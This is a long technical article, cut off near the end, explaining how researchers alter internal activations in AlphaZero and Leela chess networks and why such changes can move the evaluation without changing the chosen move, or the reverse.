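# Value and policy effects of concept interventions in AlphaZero-style networks

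## What are the value head, the policy head and a concept intervention?

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules, and it did not lose a game in a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. Its neural network takes in a position and returns an estimate of how the game will end and a probability for every legal move. A tree search uses both to choose the move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, uses the same method. Its developers publish their networks, so much of the recent research on how chess networks work internally uses Leela.

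Research on AlphaZero-style networks has found internal activity that corresponds to ideas chess players would recognise, such as pins and threats to the king. Researchers can also alter this activity while the network is running and watch its two outputs. The estimate of the result may shift while the preferred move stays the same, or the other way round.

### The trunk and the two heads

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as a single function with two outputs:

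(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position, θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, **p** is the list of move probabilities, and v is the expected result on a scale where a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The two outputs share most of their computation. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes 20 blocks of layers in sequence, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers, the block's activations. These shared layers are the trunk, which the paper calls the torso. Two small sets of further layers, the value head and the policy head, compute v and **p** respectively from the trunk's final activations.

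One example is Leela's T82 network, which *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes in full. T82 is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 95 million weights. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board rather than pieces of words. The input records what stands on each square now and in the seven preceding positions, along with castling rights and similar details. The network turns each square into a vector of 768 numbers. Fifteen layers then update the 64 vectors, and in every layer each square can take in information from all the others. The value head and the policy head both start from the resulting 49,152 numbers (64 × 768).

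The policy head passes each square's vector through a small network, then makes two vectors from the result: a source vector for moves that start on the square and a target vector for moves that end there. To score the move from e2 to e4, the head multiplies the source vector of e2 by the target vector of e4, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Repeating this for every pair of squares gives a 64 by 64 table of move scores. Two extra branches handle pawn promotions. The head then removes illegal moves and applies a softmax, which turns the remaining scores into positive numbers that sum to 1.

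The value head compresses. It reduces each square's vector to 32 numbers, lays the 64 results end to end as a list of 2,048, shrinks that list to 128 numbers and finally to three scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for the side to move. The evaluation v is the win probability minus the loss probability. This single number hides something: a dead draw and a wild position with equal chances of winning and losing both give v = 0. An intervention could therefore change the three probabilities a good deal and leave v where it was. (T82 also has a third head, which predicts how many moves the game has left.)

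The value head has no output for individual moves. To rank moves by value, one has to make each move on the board, run the network on the resulting position, and reverse the sign of the value, since the opponent is now to move. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built two players from a newer Leela network, both without tree search. The player that took the policy head's top move reached an Elo rating of 2374 and solved 93.5% of a set of chess puzzles. The player that evaluated the position after every legal move reached 2466 and 97.2%, with about 20 times the computation. Either head can thus choose moves without search, and the two players sometimes choose different moves even though they share a trunk.

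The heads also differ between networks. T82 concatenates its square vectors, while the network of Monroe and colleagues averages the 64 square vectors before it computes the result. Concatenating lets the value head give each square its own weights, whereas averaging treats all squares alike. Judging from the layouts rather than from measurements, the same change on one square could therefore affect v by different amounts in the two designs.

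### What each head learns to predict

Training adjusts the weights so as to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible. For AlphaZero it is

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the evaluation with z, the game's actual result. The second compares the policy head's probabilities with **π**, the distribution over moves that the search produced in that position, and is smallest when the two match. The third penalizes large weights, and c sets how strongly.

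AlphaZero computes the distribution **π** by counting how many search simulations begin with each move. It ran 800 simulations for each move of its training games. Suppose that 480 of them began with one move, 240 with a second and 80 with a third. The policy target for that position is then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the side to move goes on to win the game, the value target is +1, whichever of the three moves it played. The policy head thus learns to predict how a search would divide its simulations among the moves, and the value head learns to predict who wins.

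The policy head also receives far more independent evidence than the value head, because each position has its own search while all the positions in a game share one result. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that this scarcity of value targets can slow the value head's training. In the Leela data used in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), a game had roughly 200 positions, and so about 200 policy targets for each result.

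T82 trains its policy head on normalized visit counts and its value head on the game's final outcome. Later networks divide the targets somewhat less strictly. Monroe and Chalmers added value heads trained on the search's estimate of the position and on a running average of the estimates a few moves later, so the search shapes the value side as well. They also added a policy target that flattens the differences between moves.

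### From the two outputs to a played move

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes the policy head's probabilities as a "first glance" at the candidate moves, and the search uses each probability as the move's prior. On every pass, the search moves down the tree, choosing moves that combine a good average value so far, a high prior and few previous visits, until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the resulting v into the value of every move along the path, reversing the sign at each step because the players alternate. Silver and colleagues point out that older engines base the value on the single best line for each side, so one large error can reach the top of the tree, whereas averaging tends to cancel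 errors out. When the search reaches its limit on positions or time, the engine plays the move with the most visits. That move can differ from the policy head's top move, so an experiment that reads only the network's outputs does not measure which move the engine would play.

### Concepts and probes

A passed pawn is a pawn with no enemy pawn in front of it on its own file or the neighbouring files, so no pawn can stop it from reaching the last rank. A pin is an attack on a piece that cannot move away without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. King safety is harder to define; chess engines compute a score for it from features such as the pawns around the king and the enemy pieces near it.

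McGrath and colleagues deliberately define a concept broadly enough to cover all such cases, as any function that takes a position and returns a number. The number may be 1 or 0, for example to show whether the side to move has both its bishops, or a point on a scale, for example to show how mobile its pieces are compared with the opponent's. They took many of their concepts from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looks for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. It defines a concept more strictly, as a "unit of knowledge" that is free of irrelevant information and useful enough that another player can learn it and solve positions with it.

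Both groups look for concepts as directions in a layer's activations. These activations are a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A concept direction is a vector in that space along which the concept is supposed to increase. Schut and colleagues call the idea that concepts are directions a strong assumption, though one with a good deal of empirical support. They accept that it may miss concepts that a network encodes in a more complicated way.

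The usual way to find a direction is a linear probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to a layer's activations so that it predicts the concept. For a concept on a scale it has the form

g(**z**) = **w**ᵀ**z** + b

where **z** holds the activations, **w** gives each of them a weight, and b is a constant. McGrath and colleagues fitted such probes at every layer of AlphaZero and at many stages of its training, on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. They tested each probe on positions it had not seen. As controls they fitted the same kind of formula to the raw input, to see what the network's own computation had added, and to random numbers in place of a concept.

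Many concepts were readable. After ten blocks, the probes accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Accuracy for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move kept rising throughout the network. For the overall threats score and the difference in piece count, accuracy peaked in an early block and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers use the information for something else instead of passing it straight to the heads. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, were hardly readable anywhere in the network.

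A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The probe is a formula that the researchers attached from outside, and neither head receives its result. The heads may give no weight to the direction the probe found. The probe may also have detected something that accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a probe fitted to king safety could be detecting whether the queens are still on the board, which is correlated with king safety in most games. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation and cannot distinguish a concept from something that accompanies it. A failed probe does not show that the concept is absent, because the penalty on the weights can hide a concept that the network spreads over many activations.

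They also used the concept scores of each position to predict the network's output v. Early in training, material was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only later. This result is also a correlation, and it concerns only the value head. Monroe and colleagues found internal features for forks and pins in a network trained to predict human moves. They likewise identified these features from the positions and squares where the features were most active, and they call their results preliminary.

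### Changing a concept inside the network

The obvious way to test a concept's effect is to change the concept by editing the board and see how the network's outputs change. Monroe and Chalmers describe a position in which Black can trap a white rook by advancing a pawn to b4. Their largest network gave this move a probability of 37%, the highest of any move, and put Black's chances at 40.3% win, 54.1% draw and 5.6% loss, so v was about 0.35. They then removed White's pawn from b2, which lets the rook escape. The probability of the advance dropped to 4.76%, a rook move became the most probable, and v fell to about 0.12. Both outputs changed, but the edit had also left White a pawn down with a different pawn structure. Some concepts cannot be changed alone even in principle. McGrath and colleagues observe that if a queen is pinned to its king, no edit to the board can remove the possibility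 of capturing the queen without also putting the king in check.

In a concept intervention, researchers run the network on a board position up to some layer, change the activations there, and let the remaining layers and the heads finish the computation. The position and the weights stay the same, so any difference in the outputs comes from the changed activations. There are three common ways to change them.

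In an ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many positions, and compare the network's outputs with and without it. In one puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues zeroed a single number that controls how much information flows from one square to another in T82, and the probability of the winning move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

In activation patching, researchers run the network on two positions that differ slightly, such as by one piece, and copy selected activations from the second run into the first. If copying the activations of one square changes the output, those activations carry information that the output depends on. Jenner and colleagues used the method on T82 in 2024, and Sandmann and colleagues repeated it. Both groups measured the odds of the correct move, which is a policy output.

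Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction:

**h′** = **h** + α**d**

Here **h** is the original activation vector, **d** is the concept direction and α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way. The direction can come from a probe's weights or from another method. For instance, Sandmann and colleagues computed which change in the activations would most increase the policy head's preference for moves that improve a concept such as king safety. They averaged this change over many positions and scaled it to the typical length of the activations at that layer. With their scaling, α = −0.5 is a large push against the concept, half as long as an average activation vector.

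The size of the push matters because, as McGrath and colleagues warn, altered activations may resemble nothing the network produces on real positions, and the later layers may then compute something incoherent. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) offers some reassurance for moderate changes. It reports that when the strength of randomly chosen features was varied with α between −2 and 2, the probability of the top move changed almost linearly with α, with an average correlation of 0.96. The test covered only the policy output, so it doesn't show how v behaves.

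A change in the trunk can affect the outputs of both heads, while one inside a head can affect only that head's output.

The value effect of an intervention is the resulting change in v, and the policy effect is the resulting change in the move probabilities. A move flip is a change in the top move. A policy effect can be considerable without a move flip, as when the top move drops from 60% to 45% and the runner-up rises from 20% to 35%. In Sandmann and colleagues' ablation, the fall in the winning move's probability was a policy effect, but it is not evidence of a flip because that move was not the network's first choice even before the ablation.

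The table below sorts interventions by whether they change the value v and whether they flip the move. A move either flips or stays the same, but almost any intervention shifts v slightly, so v counts as changed only if it shifts by more than some threshold, such as the shift that random directions of the same length produce.

| Evaluation (v) | Policy head's top move | What the experimenter sees |
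|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | The position counts as better or worse, and the same move stays on top. Its probability may still have risen or fallen. |
| Changed | Changed | Both outputs respond, as they did when the pawn left b2, although that was a change to the board. |
| Unchanged | Changed | Another move takes the lead while the expected result stays about the same. |
| Unchanged | Same | Neither measure responds. The network may not use the concept in this position, the push may have been too weak, or the probabilities may have shifted without a flip. |

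## Why can an intervention change the evaluation but not the move, or the reverse?

The evaluation describes a whole position, while choosing a move means comparing the available moves. A concept can therefore matter a great deal to the evaluation and be useless for choosing a move. For example, if White is a pawn down in an endgame and cannot win it back, the missing pawn lowers the evaluation but doesn't help choose a move, because White will still be a pawn down whichever move it plays.

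### Shared and relative shifts

Suppose White has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the value head assigns the resulting positions values of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 from White's side. Suppose also that the current position's value equals that of the best move, 0.30. Trained networks follow this rule only loosely, for reasons given at the end of the section. Researchers now alter a concept in all three resulting positions. The table gives the original values and three possible results.

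| Move | Before | 0.20 off every move | 0.08 added to B | 0.08 added to B, 0.03 off every move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Best move and evaluation | A, 0.30 | A, 0.10 | B, 0.33 | B, 0.30 |

Subtracting 0.20 from every move's value is a shared shift. The evaluation drops from 0.30 to 0.10, but A stays 0.05 ahead of B, so the move doesn't change. Adding 0.08 to B alone is a relative shift, meaning one that differs between moves. It puts B ahead of A, so the move changes, but the evaluation rises only from 0.30 to 0.33. In the last column, a small shared shift cancels that rise, so the move changes while the evaluation stays at 0.30.

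In general, let q be a move's value before the intervention and δ the change in it. B overtakes A when

δ_B − δ_A > q_A − q_B

Any amount common to both changes drops out of the left-hand side, whereas the evaluation keeps it in full.

Intervening on the same concept can change the evaluation or the move, depending on the position. Consider an intervention that makes a pin count as more harmful. If no legal move breaks the pin, the intervention lowers the value of every move about equally, so the ranking of moves should change little. If one king move breaks the pin, the intervention lowers the value of every other move, and the king move may become the preferred one.

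The policy head has a matching cancellation. Because of the softmax, the scores ℓ that it gives to two moves a and b satisfy

log(p_a / p_b) = ℓ_a − ℓ_b

Adding the same amount to every score leaves every probability where it was.

All this follows from arithmetic, but finding out how much of a real concept's effect is shared between moves requires evaluating the position after every legal move, with and without the intervention. Schut et al. and Sandmann et al. scored their interventions by counting correct moves. That count cannot detect a shared shift, because such a shift does not change the chosen move.

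### Each head responds to its own directions

The two heads apply different weights to the trunk's activations, so a push that moves one output may hardly move the other. For a small push of strength α along a concept direction **d**, calculus gives both effects:

change in v ≈ α ∇v · **d**

change in log(p_a / p_b) ≈ α ∇(log p_a − log p_b) · **d**

The gradient ∇v lists how fast v changes as each activation changes, and the dot product adds up the contributions of all the activations that **d** alters. The second line does the same for the balance between moves a and b. Either product can be zero while the other is large.

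In an imaginary network with two activations, suppose that raising the first by one unit adds 0.5 to the evaluation v without changing the policy, while raising the second by one unit adds 2 to log(p_a / p_b) without changing v. Raising the first by 0.4 then increases v by 0.2, and raising the second by 0.4 multiplies the odds of move a against move b by about 2.2. A concept direction in a real network will usually have some component of each kind.

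An exactly zero value effect is easier to produce than an exactly zero policy effect. A direction that leaves v unchanged has to satisfy only one equation. In a position with 30 legal moves, a direction that leaves every move probability unchanged has to satisfy 29, one for each independent ratio between the probabilities.

AlphaZero's layer sizes suggest that its policy and value heads can draw on very different information from the trunk. According to Schut and colleagues, the first layer of the policy head has 16,384 activations, as many as the end of the trunk, while the first layer of the value head has only 64. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games through the network and found that the activations occupied 8,269 dimensions at the end of the trunk, 6,771 in the policy head's first layer and 64 in the value head's. If the value head begins with a linear step, as it does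 in the network of Monroe and Chalmers, then a push along at least 16,320 of the trunk's 16,384 output dimensions cannot affect v, in any position or at any strength, though it can still affect the policy.

The value head seems to retain familiar concepts. Schut and colleagues looked for concept directions inside both heads and tested whether each direction ranked unseen positions with the concept above those without it. For concepts about which pieces are on the board, the ranking held 98% of the time in the value head's first layer and 99% in the policy head's. For concepts from Stockfish's evaluation, the figures were 75% and 77%. The value head did worse when they had only a few examples to fit the direction. They speculate that it merges simple concepts, for instance by encoding bishops and knights together. In a layer that did this, pushing activations towards "bishop" would also push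 them towards "knight".

In a transformer such as T82, the effect of a change also depends on its location. The policy head scores a move from the vectors of its starting and target squares. If a pawn has no legal move and the side to move cannot capture it, no legal move starts or ends on its square. Changing only that square's vector at the end of the trunk therefore has exactly zero policy effect, but it can still change the evaluation because the value head uses all 64 squares. This is also a deduction from the layout. It does not hold for changes in earlier layers, where attention can carry the change to other squares before either head receives it.

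Whether a direction has a policy effect or a value effect also depends on how researchers obtained it. Sandmann and colleagues derived their steering directions from the policy output, so those directions should have a policy effect, at least on average, but may or may not have a value effect. A probe's direction doesn't come from either head's gradient, so it isn't guaranteed to have either effect. Gradients also vary between positions, so a direction may have a large value effect in one position and none in the next.

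Experimental results support the policy side of this account. Sandmann and colleagues found that, for most of the safety-related concepts they tested, steering along the concept direction improved puzzle solving much more than steering along random directions, so the direction of steering matters as well as its size. Testing the whole account would require computing both dot products for the same direction in the same positions and comparing them with the changes in the two outputs.

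### The heads learn from different targets

Training can lead the value and policy heads to use different information. The loss has a separate term for each output, so errors in predicting the result change the value head's weights but not the policy head's, and errors in predicting the search's visits do the opposite. Both kinds of error change the trunk's weights, so the trunk has to keep information that either head needs.

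A permanent pawn deficit helps predict the result, so the value head should learn to use it. The policy head has little reason to use it, because it is of little help in predicting how the search will divide its visits among the moves. The opposite case arises when several moves are equally good, because the policy head must still predict which of them the search will visit most, even though the choice does not affect the expected result.

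Schut and colleagues give an example from a drawn endgame. AlphaZero, playing Black, pushed a pawn to g4, which forced the draw at once. A grandmaster objected that other moves, such as queen to d2, also held the draw without risk and left White chances to go wrong. AlphaZero's training assumes an equally strong opponent and rewards only the result, so it gives no credit for setting practical problems and no penalty for winning slowly. An intervention that changed the top move from the pawn push to the queen move should therefore leave the evaluation near zero.

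Training does little to settle the policy head's preferences among moves of equal value. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) gives the search formula, under which moves with equal average values receive visits roughly in proportion to their priors. The policy head then trains on these visit counts, so it learns much the same preference it already had. Interventions may easily change the choice between such moves, because no difference in value favors the original one.

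The value and policy training targets are documented to differ, but it is an inference that this difference explains why an intervention can change one output without the other. One could test this directly by training otherwise identical networks on different targets and applying the same intervention to each.

### A move flips at a threshold, and the evaluation flattens at its ends

The policy head's probabilities change gradually, but the top move changes only when another move overtakes it. Monroe and Chalmers describe a position in which a single king move holds the draw, and their largest network gives that move 92.8%. Even if one other move had all the remaining 7.2%, an intervention would have to cut the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of nearly 13 to change the top move. The evaluation there is about −0.19 and could change a lot in either direction before that happened.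 If the top two moves had 41% and 40% instead, a change of under 3% in the ratio would be enough.

How often an intervention changes the chosen move depends on the test positions as well as the concept. The same shift in the underlying scores will change the move more often in a set with many near-ties than in a set where each position has one dominant move.

The evaluation has no such threshold, but it responds weakly near its limits. Leaving draws aside, let x be the value head's score for a win minus its score for a loss. The softmax then gives

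v = tanh(x / 2)

Increasing x from 0 to 1 raises the evaluation v from 0 to 0.46, but increasing x from 6 to 7 raises v only from 0.995 to 0.998, a change about 150 times smaller. The evaluation is also insensitive when a draw is almost certain and the win and loss probabilities are both close to zero.

Sandmann and colleagues list T82's evaluations after each of the 28 legal moves in one puzzle. For 23 moves the probability of losing is above 99%, and for 12 of those it rounds to 100.0%. Stockfish still finds large differences among these 12 moves. Some allow a forced mate, while others leave the player the equivalent of seven to nine pawns behind. An intervention could reorder the 12 moves in the policy without any visible change in their values. It could also make the position look better or worse in the network's internal scores while barely changing v.

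The flattening follows from the formula, and T82's figures show that real evaluations reach the flat region. How often the flattening explains a missing value effect is unknown. Comparing the value head's scores before the softmax would help answer this, since those scores do not flatten in this way.

### An intervention inside one head cannot reach the other

Schut and colleagues number AlphaZero's layers in a single sequence. The trunk ends at layer 19, the value head is layers 20 to 22, and the policy head is layers 23 and 24. Both heads take the output of layer 19 as input and run in parallel, so layer 23 does not come after layer 22 in the computation, despite the numbering.

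| Where the activations change | Can v change? | Can the move probabilities change? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 19 or earlier | Yes | Yes |
| Layers 20 to 22 | Yes | No |
| Layers 23 and 24 | No | Yes |

The zeros in this table follow from the network's architecture, so they need no test and give no information about the concept. If researchers amplify king safety at layer 23 and v does not change, this does not show that king safety is irrelevant to the evaluation, because layer 23 does not feed into v. Schut and colleagues amplified concepts at layers 18, 19 and 23 and looked only at the policy's top move. The evaluation may also have changed at layers 18 and 19, but their scores do not record it.

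The separation holds for one pass through the network on one position. A search combines the outputs of many passes, so a change confined to one head can still affect the played move.

### Consistency between policy and value

One might expect the two outputs to agree, since a good move is a move that leads to a good position. For perfect play this is a theorem. Let s_a be the position after move a, and let v* be the value of a position when both sides play perfectly. Then

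v*(s) = max_a [−v*(s_a)]

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A perfect policy gives probability only to moves that reach this maximum. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) calls this agreement between policy and value policy–value consistency. It is an instance of the Bellman optimality condition, a basic equation of reinforcement learning. Even perfect consistency would not always determine the move, because under perfect play a chess position is won, drawn or lost, so many moves may share the best value.

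As Narayanan and colleagues point out, the agreement breaks down when the player is imperfect. If a player chooses each move with probability π(a) and goes on playing in the same way, as does the opponent, the expected result is an average over the moves:

v(s) = Σ_a π(a) [−v(s_a)]

AlphaZero's value head learns from games between imperfect players, so its output is not guaranteed to match the best move's value. If a player often misses the winning move, the expected result is lower than that move's value. The loss has no term that compares v before and after a move, or that compares the policy's choice with the values of the resulting positions.

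The puzzle with 28 legal moves shows how inconsistent T82 can be. T82 evaluates the position at −0.52 before the winning move, a rook capture, and at +0.99 after it. Its policy gives the capture 31.6% and a losing king move 53.0%. Weighting each move's value by its policy probability gives an average of about −0.31 (calculated from the published figures). The evaluation of −0.52 therefore matches neither the value after the best move nor the average.

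The network evaluates each position separately, so its errors can vary between positions and add to the mismatch. Neumann and Gros compared value heads trained on Connect Four with exact solutions of the game. The average error tended to grow as positions became rarer, even though a conventional solver solved the rare ones much faster. The network may therefore misjudge a position and its successors by different amounts. Their networks were small and did not play chess, so the size of this effect in Leela or AlphaZero is unknown.

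The policy and value heads must disagree often enough to affect playing strength. If they were consistent, a player that follows the policy and a player that maximizes the value of the next position would choose the same moves, apart from ties. Monroe and Chalmers list an Elo rating of 1620 for AlphaZero's policy without search and 1853 for its value head used to choose moves in this way. The value player solved 82.1% of a set of puzzles, and the policy player solved 61.0%.

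Disagreement between the policy and value heads can also be informative. Narayanan and colleagues fine-tuned T82 on 256 million positions from human games, so that its policy head predicts the move a player of a given rating will make and its value head predicts that player's result. They then looked for positions where the value head predicted a better result for another move than for the player's usual choice. Their "interventions" replace a player's move and do not change the network's activations. In simulations with one replacement per game, choosing the move by the human value estimate gave better results than choosing Stockfish's move. The disagreement therefore identified moves that helped, which random error would not do. However, this network was trained to imitate people, so its policy is suboptimal by design.

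In a consistent network, the policy's top move is never one that the value head, under the same intervention, rates below an alternative. An intervention can still change such a network's evaluation without changing its move, as the shared shift did in the three-move example. T82 is inconsistent even without an intervention, most clearly in the puzzles where its policy rejects a winning move that its value head rates highest.

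## Which outputs have intervention studies measured, and can the effects be compared?

Researchers have mostly measured what an intervention does to the policy. Of the five studies compared here, one also recorded how the value head responded to the same interventions. The policy and value outputs mostly changed together in that study, but its test positions made this likely. The studies also define an effect differently, so a larger number in one study doesn't mean that its network relies more on the concept.

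### Measures of a change in value or policy

The simplest measure of a value effect is the change in v. Another is the change in the win log odds:

log(p_win / (1 − p_win))

Log odds stay sensitive near the limits, where v hardly moves. A fall in the win probability from 99.5% to 99% lowers the log odds by 0.70, as much as a fall from 50% to 33%. But log odds treat draws and losses alike. If the network gives a position 60% wins, 30% draws and 10% losses, v is 0.50. An intervention that turns 20 percentage points of wins into draws lowers v to 0.30, while one that turns them into losses lowers v to 0.10. The win log odds fall by 0.81 in both cases.

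On the policy side, researchers can track the probability or the log odds of a single move, usually the correct one. To compare all the moves at once they can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With P as the move probabilities before the intervention, Q as those after it, and M as the average of the two, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M)

The divergence ranges from 0, if nothing changes, to about 0.69, if P and Q have no moves in common. The move-flip rate is the share of positions in which the top move changes. The puzzle solve rate is the share of puzzles in which the top move is a correct answer.

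These measures can disagree badly. The next table gives two invented positions with three legal moves each.

| | Before (A, B, C) | After (A, B, C) | Change in log odds of A | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Top move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 97%, 2%, 1% | 60%, 30%, 10% | −3.07 | 0.12 | A stays on top |
| Position 2 | 42%, 40%, 18% | 40%, 42%, 18% | −0.08 | 0.0002 | B replaces A |

In position 1 the log odds of A fall 37 times as far as in position 2, yet A remains the top move.

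An intervention can change the network's top move without changing its solve rate. If it corrects ten puzzles out of a hundred but makes the network fail ten it had solved, the solve rate stays the same, although the top move changed in at least twenty positions. Replacing one wrong move with another also leaves the solve rate unchanged.

### Early studies: AlphaZero in 2023 and T82 in 2024

In 2023, Schut and colleagues amplified concepts in AlphaZero and measured its solve rate on puzzles from the Strategic Test Suite, which has 100 positions for each theme. The results are relative changes, so a rise from 50 correct answers to 55 counts as 10%. Amplifying a concept could raise the solve rate, and it helped most for the concept directions that had done best on unseen positions.

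They did not record v, and doing so would have needed an extra control because of how they amplified the concept. With **z** as the activations and **d** as the concept direction, their formula is

**z′** = (1 − α)**z** + αβ (‖**z**‖ / ‖**d**‖) **d**

They found that β = 0.01 worked best overall. If α is 0.5, the formula halves the original activations and adds a concept vector only 0.5% as long as the original activation vector, so most of the change comes from shrinking the activations. If the later layers simply scaled their outputs in proportion to their inputs, this halving would halve every move score without changing the top move, and would move the value estimate v towards 0. AlphaZero's later layers are more complicated, but v could still shift for reasons unrelated to the concept. Shrinking the activations without adding the concept vector would show how much of the shift to discount.

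*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) is the only study here with results for both heads. It investigated whether T82 works out future moves within a single pass, without tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that T82 solved and a much smaller Leela network did not. They altered each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or relocating a piece, choosing changes that made T82 reject the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network. From these they selected the altered position with the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence in the smaller network's policy. The activations they then copied from the altered position into the original were therefore likely to carry tactical details that the smaller network had missed.

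The experiment tested one square at a time. The important squares included the one the player moves a piece to after the opponent's reply. Copying that square's activations at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

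The average fall of 1.88 in log odds is not enough to work out how often the top move changed. T82 gave the correct move a probability of at least 50% in every puzzle, and perhaps often much more. A move that starts at 90% and loses 1.88 in log odds still has 58%, so it stays the top move. The same is true of any move that starts above 87%. A move that starts near 50% would probably lose the top position after a fall of that size, unless several other moves share the lost probability.

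In an appendix, Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions and measured the effect on the win log odds. They expected similar results, because most of the computation takes place in the shared trunk, and largely found them. The squares that mattered for the correct move also mattered for the win probability.

The similarity extends to individual attention heads, which carry information between squares within a layer and are unrelated to the value and policy heads. Head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect on the correct move. It often carries information from the landing square of the player's later move back to that of the immediate move. Intervening on L12H12 also lowered the win log odds by 0.49, which Jenner and colleagues consider about as large as its policy effect.

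But L14H3, an attention head in the final layer, clearly stood out for the value head and not for the policy. Judging from the scale of Jenner and colleagues' plot, its average effect on the win log odds was around 1, roughly twice that of L12H12. The layout of T82 may explain the difference. No information passes between squares after the final layer's attention step, so anything L14H3 writes to squares other than the correct move's start and target can affect the evaluation without changing that move's score. Jenner and colleagues do not offer an explanation, and testing this one would require checking which squares L14H3 writes to.

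The L14H3 result is the most direct evidence in these studies that a change inside the trunk can affect value much more than policy. However, L14H3 is a network component, and nobody has shown that it represents a particular concept.

Every puzzle has exactly one winning move, which weakens the evidence from the general agreement between the policy and value heads. If an intervention stops the network from detecting the win, the value of that move drops and no other move can make up for it, so the evaluation should fall along with the move's probability. In positions with several good moves, one could fall without the other much more often.

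### Studies since 2025

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the method on the same version of T82 and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on the square of the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, patching L12H12 lowered the score of the correct move by 0.73. In puzzles where all three moves land on different squares, no attention head had a strong effect. Jenner and colleagues had filtered their puzzles for difficulty, which raised the share with a reply on the first move's square from 47% to 83%, so their averages for L12H12 depend heavily on the mix of puzzles.

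Cruz measured only the policy, using a measure called "log odds reduction", as in the earlier study by Jenner and colleagues, but defined as the fall in the log-probability of the correct move. When a move falls from 90% to 58%, its log odds drop by 1.87 but its log-probability drops by only 0.44. If Cruz's figures follow the written definition, they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, even though the network and most of the puzzles are the same. Cruz also studied puzzles with two good continuations and found that disturbing the squares of one often made the network switch to the other, so these interventions can cause move flips as well as change the probabilities.

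*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) concerns BT4, a newer Leela network. The researchers trained replacement layers that approximate BT4's layers as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active on any square. They could then strengthen, remove or copy a single feature and record the change in a move's probability.

Their main example is a position where White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move 28.8%, while its top move, a pawn capture on g7, got 35.8%. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers copied it to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the mating move fell to 9.3%. When they pushed strongly against three features that carry information about White's bishop, it fell to 0.7%. Neither change was a move flip, because the mating move was not the top move before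 either intervention.

Removing a feature that marks White's own pawn on g2 had the opposite effect. The mating move rose to 90.6% and became the top move. The researchers also list the scores before the softmax, which reveal where the rise came from:

| Move | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 2.04 | 3.53 | +1.49 |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 2.26 | −0.79 | −3.05 |
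| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −2.24 | −4.19 |

The intervention raised the mating move by less than it lowered the two competing moves, so better recognition of the checkmate would explain only the smaller part of the rise to 90.6%. An intervention can change the probability of a single move a great deal through its effect on other moves.

Two features in BT4's final layer track its evaluation, v. One tends to be active across the whole board when v is above 0.8, and the other when v is below −0.8. In a check against BT4's outputs, 89.9% and 83.1% of the sampled activations fit these descriptions. Both features are obvious candidates for an intervention with a large effect on v, but the study defines a feature's effect on the output as the change in a move's probability, so it does not show whether removing either feature would change v.

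Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, come closest to named chess concepts. They built one vector each for forks, pins and skewers (a skewer attacks a valuable piece, which must move and expose a piece behind it) in Maia networks, which learned to predict the moves of human players at a given rating. For each tactic, they calculated how a small change in each activation would alter the probability of the solution to each of 40 puzzles, then averaged the results to get the vector.

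They scaled each vector so that it changed the policy by a fixed amount, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1. This is another measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P log(P / Q)

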